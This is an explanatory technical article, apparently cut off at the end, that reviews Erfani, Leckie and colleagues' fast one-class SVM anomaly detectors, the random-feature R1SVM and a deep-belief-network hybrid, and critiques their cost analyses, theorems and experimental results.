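# Deep and large-scale one-class anomaly detection by Sarah Erfani, Christopher Leckie and colleagues

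## The one-class SVM and why it was slow on large data

In 2015 and 2016, Sarah Erfani, Christopher Leckie and colleagues published two methods for anomaly detection, which means finding records in a dataset that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Typical uses are catching fraud, spotting network intruders and diagnosing machine faults. Both methods start from a standard detector, the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), which is accurate on small datasets but very slow on large ones. Sutharshan Rajasegarar and Shanika Karunasekera worked on both papers, and Mahsa Baktashmotlagh worked on the first. The group was based at the University of Melbourne and at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government.

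A one-class SVM normally relies on a kernel, a function that compares records two at a time, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Erfani's group avoided the kernel in two methods that share a design. Both first put each record through a feature map, a function that turns it into a new list of numbers, and then train a linear one-class SVM, the kind that needs the least computation, on those lists. *R1SVM* (Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2015) used cosines of random projections as the new numbers. *High-dimensional and large-scale anomaly detection using a linear one-class SVM* (Erfani, Rajasegarar and colleagues, 2016) took them from a deep belief network, a neural network that learns features without labels, one layer at a time.

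Both papers deal with unsupervised detection. The training records are unlabeled and may include a few anomalies, so the detector relies on the assumption that most records are normal. Labels are used only at the end, to measure how well it did. The measure in the 2015 paper is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal records wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, two anomalies and three normal records make six pairs, and if five of the six are ranked correctly, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, a detector can have an AUC of 1 and still have a badly placed threshold.

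### Separating the data from the origin

The idea behind the one-class SVM is older than its name. In 1963 Vladimir Vapnik and a collaborator proposed to describe a set of unlabelled points by a hyperplane (a flat boundary, the counterpart of a line in two dimensions) that separates them from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. The approach then lay idle for more than three decades. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, blamed two shortcomings: the boundary had to be flat in the space of the raw data, and the method had no way of coping with outliers. They repaired both. Their detector solves this problem:

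minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

n is the number of training records, and xᵢ is the i-th record, a list of d numbers. The feature map φ turns each record into a point in a feature space. The vector w holds one weight per feature, and the offset ρ sets the position of the hyperplane w·φ(x) = ρ. Each record has a slack ξᵢ, which is zero if the record is on the far side of the hyperplane from the origin and otherwise measures how far w·φ(xᵢ) falls below ρ. The hyperplane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖, so the first and last terms together push it towards the data, while the middle term adds a penalty for each record on the origin's side.

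A new record x then gets the verdict

f(x) = sgn(w·φ(x) − ρ)

where sgn keeps only the sign: +1 for normal, −1 for anomalous. The number inside the brackets is the score that an AUC needs.

The parameter ν, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for slack. With 2,000 training records and ν = 0.05, νn = 100, so each unit of slack adds 1/100 to the total. At most 100 records can then end up outside the boundary. If 150 did, lowering ρ by a tiny amount would raise the last term by that amount, but it would also reduce the slack penalty by a hundredth of that amount for each of the 150 records. The total would fall, so it could not have been at its minimum. The same argument rules out any number above 100.

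Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, in general, the fraction of training records outside the boundary is at most ν, and the fraction that are support vectors, the records that determine the boundary, is at least ν. Under mild conditions, both fractions approach ν as the data grow. On small samples, the two fractions can differ widely. In one of their toy runs with ν = 0.1, 3% of the points were outside the boundary and 24% were support vectors.

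In unsupervised work, the user has to guess ν because the training data is unlabelled. If 5% of the records are anomalies and the user sets ν to 0.01, the boundary must enclose at least four fifths of those anomalies.

### The kernel and what it costs

Nothing so far fixes φ. Support vector methods usually leave it implicit and work with a kernel, which gives the inner product of two records in the feature space without computing the features:

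k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y)

The usual choice is the RBF, or Gaussian, kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), where c sets the width. It equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between records grows. As Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out, a hyperplane can always separate data mapped by this kernel from the origin of the feature space. Every record has an inner product of 1 with itself, so all records lie at distance 1 from the origin. The inner products between records are all positive, which confines the data to one corner of the space.

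To use a kernel, one rewrites the problem in its dual form, with one unknown αᵢ per record in place of one weight per feature:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The weight vector is w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), and the decision function becomes

f(x) = sgn(Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ)

A new record's score is thus a weighted sum of its similarities to the training records, minus ρ. Records with αᵢ above zero are the support vectors, and the rest drop out of the sum. In the example above, no αᵢ can exceed 1/100 and they must add up to 1, so at least 100 records must be support vectors. When ν = 1, every record gets the same weight and the detector becomes a plain density estimate with a threshold. It places a bump on each training record, adds up the bumps, and flags any new record where the sum is low.

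The double sum is the problem because it runs over every pair of records, so the table of their kernel values, the kernel matrix, has n² entries. For 2,000 records that is 4 million numbers, or 32 MB at 8 bytes each, which fits easily in memory. For 40,000 records, the largest size in the 2015 experiments, the matrix has 1.6 billion entries and takes 12.8 GB. Erfani and colleagues trained on 80% of the records, but the matrix for 32,000 records still takes 8.2 GB, about all the memory of the 8 GB machine they used.

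Memory is not quite a hard wall. The matrix is symmetric, so half of it would do, and solvers such as sequential minimal optimisation, which adjusts a couple of the αᵢ at a time, can compute entries as they need them. Time is harder to get around. Erfani and colleagues put the training time of such a solver with an RBF kernel at roughly O(dn²), meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of features and to the square of the number of records. Going from 2,000 records to 40,000 multiplies it by 400. (They give O(dn²) for memory as well, which looks too high for the matrix itself, since it holds one number per pair however many features there are.)

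Using the detector is slow too. Each new record must be compared with every support vector, and there are at least νn of those, so a detector trained on more data takes longer to classify each record. With 32,000 training records and ν = 0.05, that means at least 1,600 kernel evaluations per record. Erfani and colleagues objected to training on a sample because a sparse sample describes the normal data less well, especially when the records have many features. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) still counted acceleration for large and high-dimensional data among the three main directions of work on these detectors.

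### Why a linear kernel is not enough

A linear kernel avoids all this. It is the ordinary inner product, k(x, y) = x·y, so the feature map leaves each record unchanged. Then w is a list of d numbers, and a solver can work on it directly without a kernel matrix. Training takes O(dn) time, so 20 times as much data takes 20 times as long. Classifying a new record takes d multiplications, regardless of the size of the training set.

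On raw data, though, a linear one-class SVM is a poor detector. It treats everything on one side of a flat boundary as normal, however far away. Suppose that records have two features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that the normal ones cluster around (0.5, 0.5). The boundary might be the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.9, just below the cluster. A record at (0.1, 0.1) is correctly rejected. But a record at (0.9, 0.9), which is just as far from the cluster, scores as more normal than the cluster itself, and one at (0.9, 0.1) is also accepted. Erfani and colleagues mention the defect only briefly, noting that a linear kernel "introduces a bias to the origin" and that an RBF kernel removes it. They probably meant that the detector measures only how close a record is to the origin along one direction. If the data surround the origin, even that fails, because no hyperplane can separate all of them from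 it.

With an RBF kernel, the normal region is bounded. A record far from all the training data, in any direction, has a similarity close to zero with every training record, so the weighted sum drops below ρ and the record counts as an anomaly. A replacement for the kernel that needs less computation has to preserve some of this behaviour, and a linear detector can do so only if the features it receives are already a suitable nonlinear transformation of the data.

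### Irrelevant features

Large datasets tend to be wide as well as long, and the 2016 paper is chiefly about width. Its authors use the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in a particular sense: irrelevant features can conceal anomalies. (More often the phrase refers to the amount of data needed to fill a space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.)

Irrelevant features can conceal an anomaly from any detector that depends on distances, including one that uses the RBF kernel. Suppose an anomaly differs from normal records by the full range of one informative feature, from 0 to 1. This adds 1 to the squared distance between them. If the data also has 500 irrelevant features, each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, they add about 83 to the squared distance between any two records, normal or not, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The anomaly's extra 1 is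 too small to stand out from that variation. The widest dataset in the 2015 experiments has 561 features, so 500 is a plausible number.

In supervised learning, labels help to show which features to ignore. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) says that the choice of features matters so much in unsupervised detection partly because, without labels, it is the user's only way to specify what counts as an anomaly. The paper also gives a geometric reason, which is that a distribution has more tails as dimensions are added, so more of the normal records fall in at least one of them.

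When the data has many dimensions, a one-class SVM also needs a large training set to cover the ways normal records vary, and its kernel computation is impractical on a set that large.

### The two rivals: SVDD and the autoencoder

Erfani and colleagues compared R1SVM with two other detectors in 2015. One was support vector data description (SVDD), the method of Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, which encloses the normal data in a sphere instead of cutting them off with a plane. It looks for a centre a and a radius R that

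minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

with C as the charge for records outside the sphere. This sounds like a different detector, but with an RBF kernel it is the same one. Expand the squared distance into ‖φ(x)‖² − 2a·φ(x) + ‖a‖². The first term is 1 for every record and the last is a constant, so being close to the centre amounts to having a large enough value of a·φ(x), and that is a hyperplane again. The results for SVDD in the 2015 paper therefore stand for the ordinary kernel one-class SVM, with its quadratic cost. (With a linear kernel the two methods part company, since a sphere is bounded and a half-space is not.)

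The other method compared was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. Its middle layer has too few units to copy everything, so the network learns the regularities that most records share and reproduces records without them less accurately. The squared difference between input and output, ‖x − x̄‖², is the anomaly score. Erfani and colleagues built a basic version with five layers, trained it one layer at a time in batches of 100 records, then adjusted the whole network by gradient descent. They flagged a record if its error exceeded the mean error on the training records by more than three standard deviations. If the mean were 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.02, the threshold would be 0.16. Anomalies among the training records raise both figures and so raise the threshold, which makes the test more lenient. This doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on the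 choice of threshold.

An autoencoder does not compare records in pairs. It trains in O(dmn) time, where m is the width of the middle layer, and needs only one batch in memory at a time, so it is much harder to outperform than SVDD on large datasets. It can be inaccurate on small datasets because it has many weights and few records to train them on.

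## R1SVM: random features in place of the kernel

R1SVM trains a linear one-class SVM on randomly generated nonlinear features. The idea comes from Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), which used it to speed up classification and regression. Erfani and colleagues applied it to the one-class SVM and believed they were the first to use nonlinear random features in a kernel method for anomaly detection.

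### The algorithm

1. Choose a number of features k (a plain number, not the kernel function) and a kernel width c. Draw k random directions s₁, …, sₖ, each a list of d numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/c. Draw k offsets b₁, …, bₖ evenly between 0 and 2π.
2. For every training record x, compute the k features zᵢ(x) = √(2/k) cos(sᵢ·x + bᵢ).
3. Train a linear one-class SVM on these lists of k numbers, which gives a weight vector w and an offset ρ.
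4. Score a new record by computing its features with the same directions and offsets, then taking w·z(x) − ρ. A negative score marks an anomaly.

Each feature is a cosine wave running through the data space in a random direction. Two records close together fall at nearly the same point on every wave, so their cosines are similar and the products of those cosines are mostly positive. For two distant records, the products are negative about as often as positive, so they roughly cancel when summed.

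The identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B), with A = s·x + b and B = s·y + b, makes this exact. The cos(A + B) term averages to zero because the offset b is random. The cos(A − B) term is cos(s·(x − y)), and its average over s is exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), the RBF kernel. So z(x)·z(y) equals the kernel on average, and a linear detector on z approximates an RBF detector on x.

The kernel estimate from any single draw of random features has some error. If two records are so far apart that their kernel value is practically 0, the estimate from k features has a standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 0.03 with 1,000 features and 0.22 with 20.

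The user has to choose ν and the kernel width as well as k, so Erfani and colleagues aren't quite right to describe k as the only parameter to set. The kernel width now determines how widely the directions spread.

### What it costs

Erfani and colleagues give these costs, where m is the width of the autoencoder's middle layer and q is the number of records in a batch:

| | SVDD | Autoencoder | R1SVM |
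|---|---|---|---|
| Training | O(dn²) | O(dmn) | O(kn) |
| Testing | O(dn) | O(dmn) | O(k + d) |
| Memory | O(dn²) | O(dq) | O(kn) |

R1SVM's lower memory use is easy to believe. With 32,000 training records and k = 20, it stores 640,000 numbers, about 5 MB, whereas the kernel matrix takes 8.2 GB.

The times given for R1SVM are too low because they leave out most of the work in step 2. Each of the k features needs an inner product of d numbers, so computing them takes O(dkn) for the training set and O(dk) for a new record. Lopez-Paz, Sra and colleagues (2014) count this work in *Randomized Nonlinear Component Analysis*. For a record with d = 561 and k = 20, this takes 11,220 multiplications, whereas k + d is only 581. The corrected training time has the same form as the autoencoder's, with k in place of m. R1SVM has the advantage of computing its features once, whereas an autoencoder goes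 through the data many times to learn its weights. Either way, training time grows in proportion to n, not n².

### Two theorems that promise little

Erfani and colleagues back the method with two theorems from earlier work. One, by Rahimi and Recht, concerns the best function that uses k random features. It compares the expected loss of that function with the lowest loss in a much larger family, whose members can combine infinitely many such features. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap is at most of the order

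(LB/√n + LB/√k) · √log(1/δ)

where L limits how steeply the loss can change and B limits the weights. More records and more features both shrink it.

This guarantee is less useful in the one-class problem than in classification, because every training record has the label +1. The loss is then max(0, 1 − f(x)), which is zero wherever f(x) is at least 1, so a detector that accepts every possible record can have zero loss. A low loss means that the detector accepts normal records, but it may still miss anomalies. The theorem doesn't cover the terms ½‖w‖² − ρ, which keep a one-class SVM from accepting everything.

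The other theorem, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues proved, is about the kernel itself. If K is the kernel matrix of n records and K̂ is its approximation from k random features, then

E‖K̂ − K‖ ≤ √(3n² ln n / k) + 2n ln n / k

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. No kernel value exceeds 1, so the norm of K is at most n. It makes sense to divide the bound by n, which gives √(3 ln n / k) + 2 ln n / k. For 2,000 records this is about 0.17 with 1,000 features, a respectable approximation. (Lopez-Paz and colleagues drop a factor of 2 from the inner products of the features. With it, their proof gives 0.24.)

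With 20 features the bound is about 1.8, which is useless because even a matrix of zeros would have an error of at most 1. The bound drops below 1 at about 49 features and below 0.1 only at about 2,600.

Yet Erfani and colleagues recommend a small k, because they found that k had little effect on accuracy and a larger one took longer to train. Lopez-Paz and colleagues kept getting better results as they went from 1,000 to 6,000 features. On a speech dataset, the total correlation their method found between sound and mouth movements rose from 68.8 to 98.6. Later theory doesn't support very small values either. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) surveys results on kernel principal component analysis in which the number of features has to grow in proportion to the number of records, n, for one kind of guarantee and to √n log n for another. With 2,000 records, √n ln n is already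 about 340.

R1SVM with few features is therefore not provably an approximate RBF detector, but it may still work. A record far from all the data sits at an unrelated point of every wave, so its normalised score, w·z(x)/‖w‖, is around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. The threshold on this scale is ρ/‖w‖, the distance of the hyperplane from the origin. If the normal records lie close enough together for that distance to be 0.7, then with k = 20 a remote record typically falls about three standard deviations below the threshold. Twenty features can thus be enough to detect remote anomalies even if they approximate individual kernel values badly. Anomalies close to the normal data are harder to detect.

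### The 2015 experiment

Erfani and colleagues tested R1SVM on six datasets from the public UCI repository and two synthetic ones. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and held out 20% of the records for testing. Then they mixed in artificial anomalies, 5% for training and 20% for testing. The main comparison averaged 1,000 runs on 2,000 records per dataset, because SVDD did much worse on larger datasets. The speed-ups below are calculated from the reported times.

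| Dataset | Features | AUC, SVDD | AUC, autoencoder | AUC, R1SVM | Training speed-up over SVDD | Training speed-up over autoencoder | Testing speed-up over SVDD | Testing speed-up over autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley (synthetic) | 20 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 200 | 78 | 2,300 | 110 |
| Forest | 54 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 400 | 89 | 1,800 | 130 |
| Banana (synthetic) | 100 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 520 | 150 | 2,000 | 220 |
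| Adult | 123 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 530 | 120 | 2,100 | 200 |
| Gas sensors | 128 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 530 | 500 | 2,600 | 220 |
| Opportunity activity | 242 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 470 | 290 | 2,300 | 530 |
| Daily and sport activity | 315 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 230 | 130 | 2,300 | 370 |
| Human activity (HAR) | 561 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 250 | 120 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Erfani and colleagues describe R1SVM as roughly 100 times faster than the autoencoder and 1,000 times faster than SVDD. The first figure is fair, even modest. The second is too high for training, which was 200 to 530 times faster, and too low for testing, which was 1,800 to 3,000 times faster.

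The exact ratios are uncertain for two reasons. First, the SVDD implementation came from a Matlab toolbox, and a solver built for speed might have narrowed the gap. Second, R1SVM's test time hardly depends on the number of features. It took 10 microseconds with 20 features and 14 with 561, although step 2 needs 28 times as many multiplications with 561. Either fixed overheads took much longer than the arithmetic or the timings leave out step 2, and Erfani and colleagues don't say which. The broad result is more certain. On larger datasets, with up to 40,000 records, the times of both R1SVM and the autoencoder grew linearly, and the autoencoder's grew much faster.

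The accuracy column is odder, because R1SVM and the autoencoder have the same AUC to two decimals on all eight datasets. Two detectors this different are unlikely to tie every time unless the test was too easy to reveal a difference.

### Were the anomalies too easy?

Erfani and colleagues generated the anomalies artificially, rather than using real faults or intrusions, by drawing every feature independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With so many features, these records all have similar averages. The average of a record's 561 features has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.012, so it falls between 0.46 and 0.54 for almost every anomaly. If the normal records average 0.3, or 0.6, a detector can separate the two groups by this average alone, without learning anything about the shape of the data.

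Distance from the centre of the data also separates uniform records from normal ones. With 561 features, a uniform record's squared distance from any fixed point averages at least 47. If normal records vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, their squared distance from it averages about 5.6. Uniform records are abnormal in nearly every feature, so extra features make them easier to find, unlike anomalies that irrelevant features can conceal.

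There is still a serious case for uniform anomalies. Without labels, we need some definition of an anomaly, and a common one is a record that falls where the data is sparse. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made this precise with a reference distribution μ. A record is anomalous if the density of the data relative to μ is at most τ at that point. They proved that finding the anomalous region is equivalent to classifying points as real data or samples from μ, with errors on the data weighted by 1/(1 + τ) and errors on the samples by τ/(1 + τ).

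If μ is uniform, the sampled points are exactly the anomalies used in the 2015 experiment. The share of them that a detector accepts estimates the volume of its normal region, and among detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one with the smallest region is best. Steinwart and colleagues also distrusted tests that use a labelled class, such as network intrusions, as the anomalies. The measured error then depends partly on whether that class really lies where the data is thin, which varies between datasets, so the results hardly generalise.

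By their argument, an AUC of 0.99 means that the region of possible records that score as more normal than a random normal record fills, on average, 1% of the cube of possible records. This would be a tight fit in two dimensions, but it is extremely loose in 561. Normal records that used only half the range of each feature would fit into about 10⁻¹⁶⁹ of the cube. In an experiment on network traffic with only 12 features, Steinwart and colleagues plotted volumes down to a millionth. Uniform anomalies are therefore legitimate, but in hundreds of dimensions an AUC rounded to two decimals is far too coarse to rank good detectors with them. Steinwart and colleagues also let the user choose a non-uniform μ to suit the anomalies that matter in the application.

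### Why the approximation beat the original

SVDD's low scores are puzzling because R1SVM, which is meant to approximate the same kernel detector, scored higher on every dataset, by 0.14 on the daily and sport activity data.

Erfani and colleagues offer two reasons why R1SVM beat SVDD with a kernel. The first is implicit regularisation. A detector with k random features has only k weights, so it can't fit its boundary to every stray training record. That is plausible, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues make a similar remark about randomised methods in general. The second is that the random features separate anomalies from normal data better. As evidence, Erfani and colleagues show images of the distances between records in two datasets, Banana and HAR, where the normal records form clearer blocks after the projection. But the images compare the projected data with the raw data, and SVDD with a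 kernel also implicitly transforms the data, so the images don't show why R1SVM did better.

Poorly chosen settings for the SVDD baseline would explain more. Erfani and colleagues do not report the kernel width or the ν they used. With ν = 1 and a very wide kernel, SVDD ranks records by their distance from the mean of the training data. If the arithmetic above is roughly right for HAR, that setting alone should have given SVDD an AUC close to 1, but it scored 0.88. Its AUC also fell as the training set grew, sharply on three datasets once there were 5,000 records, although more data from the same source should normally help such a detector.

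A later paper, *R1STM* (Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2016), did tune the baseline, choosing ν and the kernel width of a one-class SVM by grid search on a validation set. The tuned SVM still reached only 0.78 to 0.90 against uniform anomalies, while R1SVM reached 0.96 to 0.99 on the same data.

That would settle the matter if the grid were known to include suitable widths. It ran from −4 to 4, presumably as exponents, but Erfani and colleagues don't give the base. The base matters because the records were so large, with 128,000 features each in this version of the Banana dataset. Two normal records that differ by 0.1 on every feature have a squared distance of 1,280. If the grid's lowest setting was 10⁻⁴, their kernel value is 0.88, which is fine. If it was 2⁻⁴, the value is e⁻⁸⁰, so even near neighbours have almost no similarity. Erfani and colleagues also report a training time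 of 477,000 seconds, over five days, for this detector on 500 records. The kernel matrix should take minutes at most, so the figure must include something else, perhaps the whole search. Poor tuning remains the likelier explanation for most of SVDD's deficit, though regularisation may account for some of it.

### Tensors, tampered data and a bounded loss

*R1STM* was mainly about tensors, which are arrays with three or more dimensions, such as a video's height, width and time. Flattening a video into one long list discards the order of its frames. R1STM instead breaks each array into a sum of simple products of vectors, computes random cosine features for the vectors, and combines their inner products into a kernel for whole arrays. It had the highest average AUC on nine datasets, at 0.99, while R1SVM and a recurrent autoencoder (a network that reads its input in sequence) both averaged 0.97.

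R1STM also had the shortest reported times, but these exclude the time taken to break up the arrays. On the Banana dataset, this step took 38 seconds and training took 2 seconds. With the step included, R1SVM was faster than R1STM on all nine datasets.

R1SVM and the recurrent autoencoder did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.75), but the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Their AUCs differed on only three of the nine datasets, and with three differences the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.25.

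Random features might also protect a detector from sabotage. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (2018), Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues considered an attacker who tampers with training data to move the boundary so that later anomalies go undetected. An attacker who doesn't know the random directions can't easily predict the effect of the tampering. They also bounded this effect by proving that the weight vector from clean data is at most 3√r/2 longer than the one from tampered data, where r is the number of random features.

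Unfortunately, this is true whatever the attacker does. Without the scaling factor, which they leave out, each record's feature vector has a length of at most √r. The weight vector is a weighted average of these vectors, so it can't be longer than √r either. They checked the bound on images of handwritten digits but reported no detection accuracy, so they haven't shown that the defence works.

*Randomized nonlinear one-class support vector machines with bounded loss function* (Razzak, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) combined random features with a loss that levels off, so that extreme outliers in the training data can't dominate. This concern is somewhat overstated for R1SVM, because its cosine features are bounded, which limits how far a record can fall below the threshold, and no record's weight can exceed 1/(νn). The bounded-loss variant had accuracies between 0.48 and 0.82 on ten benchmark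 datasets, including gas sensor and human activity data. These results can't be compared with R1SVM's AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on such data, because accuracy depends on the threshold.

Razzak, Moustafa and colleagues (2021), in *One-class tensor machine with randomized projection for large-scale anomaly detection*, did the same for tensors and compared their method with R1STM on 14 datasets, again with uniform anomalies added. R1STM's AUC was again between 0.97 and 0.99 on four datasets that the R1STM paper had used, but it was much lower on others, with 0.81 on Ionosphere, 0.73 on Lungs and 0.69 on Sonar. The bounded loss raised these to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.74.

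## The hybrid model: a deep belief network feeding a linear one-class SVM

R1SVM draws its random directions independently of the data. Every input feature, relevant or not, gets weights from the same distribution, so the cosines are as vulnerable to irrelevant features as the RBF kernel is. In their 2016 paper, Erfani and colleagues kept the linear one-class SVM but fed it features that a deep belief network (DBN) had learned from the training records. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2018), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, cite the 2016 paper as an example of a hybrid model, in which a network learns features and a separate classical detector uses them. Erfani's publication list records a best paper award for the 2016 paper.

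### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A DBN is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has two layers of units, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). The visible units hold a record, one unit per feature, and the hidden units respond to patterns in it. Every visible unit has a connection to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer have no connections to each other, which is the restriction in the name. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, defines the energy of a joint state of the two layers as

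E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

where vᵢ and hⱼ are the states of visible unit i and hidden unit j, aᵢ and bⱼ are their biases, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. The probability of a joint state is proportional to e^(−E), so states with low energy are likely. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the training records likely.

Given a record, each hidden unit turns on independently of the others, with probability

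p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Take a hidden unit with weights 1, −2 and 0.5 and no bias. The record (1, 0, 1) gives it a total input of 1.5, so it turns on with probability σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The energy leads to the same answer. It is −1.5 with the unit on and 0 with it off, so "on" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as "off".

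Exact training would need averages over all joint states, and a machine with 100 visible and 50 hidden units has 2¹⁵⁰ of them. Hinton proposed a shortcut, contrastive divergence, in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). One step goes like this:

1. Set the visible units to a training record and turn each hidden unit on or off at random, with the probability above.
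2. Reconstruct the record from the hidden states, using p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ).
3. Compute the hidden units' probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon), where ε is the learning rate and the angle brackets are averages over a batch of records.

If the hidden unit in the example turns on and the visible biases are zero, the reconstruction is (0.73, 0.12, 0.62), which gives the hidden unit a probability of 0.69. Multiplying each visible value by the corresponding hidden probability gives 0.82, 0 and 0.82 for the record, and 0.51, 0.08 and 0.43 for the reconstruction. With ε = 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.031, the second falls by 0.008 and the third rises by 0.039. The next reconstruction of this record will be slightly closer to the original.

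The method works well enough in practice, although Hinton acknowledges that it only crudely approximates the gradient it is meant to follow and cites a proof that it doesn't follow the gradient of any function.

This kind of training should help with irrelevant features that vary independently. A bias alone can reproduce a visible unit's average, so the weights are useful only for features that vary together. The 500 independent irrelevant features in the earlier example should end up with weights near zero. But irrelevant features often vary together, like the pixels of a video when the lighting changes, and these will occupy hidden units because unlabelled data doesn't show that lighting is unimportant. An RBM may also fail to represent a feature that would reveal anomalies, if that feature is independent of all the others.

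### From stacked layers to a detector

One RBM gives one layer of features. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, showed how to add more. They train an RBM on the data, freeze its weights, use its hidden units' outputs as the training data for the next RBM, and so on. They proved that each added layer improves a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the data, assuming for simplicity that all layers have the same number of units. This doesn't guarantee that the top layer will separate anomalies from normal records. The layers in the 2016 model presumably get narrower, since Nguyen and Vien (2018), in *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features*, describe its DBN as a way to reduce the number of dimensions.

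The rest of the detector works as in R1SVM. Each record passes through the trained layers, and the top layer's outputs form its feature vector. A linear one-class SVM then trains on these vectors instead of on random cosines.

The hybrid model has far more settings for the user to choose than R1SVM. Hinton's list for a single RBM includes the learning rate, the momentum, the number of hidden units, the initial weights and the batch size. Unsupervised work has no labels that could show which settings detect anomalies best. The obvious substitute is the reconstruction error, but Hinton advises using it without trusting it, because it can fall while the model gets no better.

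### Can a linear kernel replace the RBF kernel?

The 2016 paper's central claim is that a linear kernel can replace nonlinear ones in the hybrid model "without loss of accuracy". The model's efficiency depends on this replacement, because using an RBF kernel on top of the DBN would bring back the quadratic training time.

The sigmoid is probably part of the reason. Its outputs are bounded and always positive, so a hyperplane can always separate the feature vectors from the origin, as with the RBF kernel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a linear detector does badly on raw data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is also bounded and non-negative.

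The other part, again an inference, is that sigmoid units can be combined to mark out a bounded region. Suppose normal records have a single feature, close to 0.5. A linear detector on the raw feature that accepts 0.5 also accepts 0.9. Now take two hidden units, σ(20(x − 0.4)), which turns on above 0.4, and σ(20(0.6 − x)), which turns on below 0.6. Their sum is 1.76 at x = 0.5 but only 1.00 at 0.1 and 0.9, so a linear detector that adds the two outputs and sets its threshold at 1.5 accepts records at 0.5 and rejects those at 0.1 and 0.9.

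A DBN may not learn such units, because its RBMs learn whatever helps to model the data, regardless of whether it helps the detector. The weight vector w is a weighted average of positive feature vectors, so all its entries are positive, and a record that turns on every top-layer unit gets the highest possible score. The linear detector therefore works only if anomalies turn on fewer of the units that normal records turn on.

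Later hybrids haven't relied on the claim much. *CLAIRE* (2026), a fault-detection system for manufacturing, uses an RBF kernel on autoencoder features because it did better than a linear one, but with an ordinary SVM trained on two labelled classes rather than a one-class SVM. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) applies a one-class SVM, also with an RBF kernel, to autoencoder features of exoplanet spectra. With noise of 20 parts per million, its AUC was 0.989, against 0.992 for a detector based on k-means clustering and 0.994 for the local outlier factor, which compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours. Since such different detectors did almost equally well on the same features, a linear one might too, but neither paper tests a linear one-class SVM on features from a DBN.

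Nguyen and Vien came closer to an independent test of the hybrid design. As a baseline for their own method, they trained an autoencoder and then a one-class SVM on its features, and described this hybrid as similar to the 2016 model. They compared it with a one-class SVM trained on the raw data. The anomalies were real records from other classes, such as handwritten sevens among ones, rather than uniform noise. The last two columns give test times for the hybrid and for a robust autoencoder, which sets aside outliers during training.

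| Dataset | Features | AUC, raw data | AUC, learned features | Test time, hybrid | Test time, robust autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForestCover | 54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 80 s | 2 s |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2.5 s | 0.2 s |
| KDDCup99 | 118 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 10 s | 0.5 s |
| USPS digits | 256 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.004 s | 0.015 s |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.1 s | 0.25 s |

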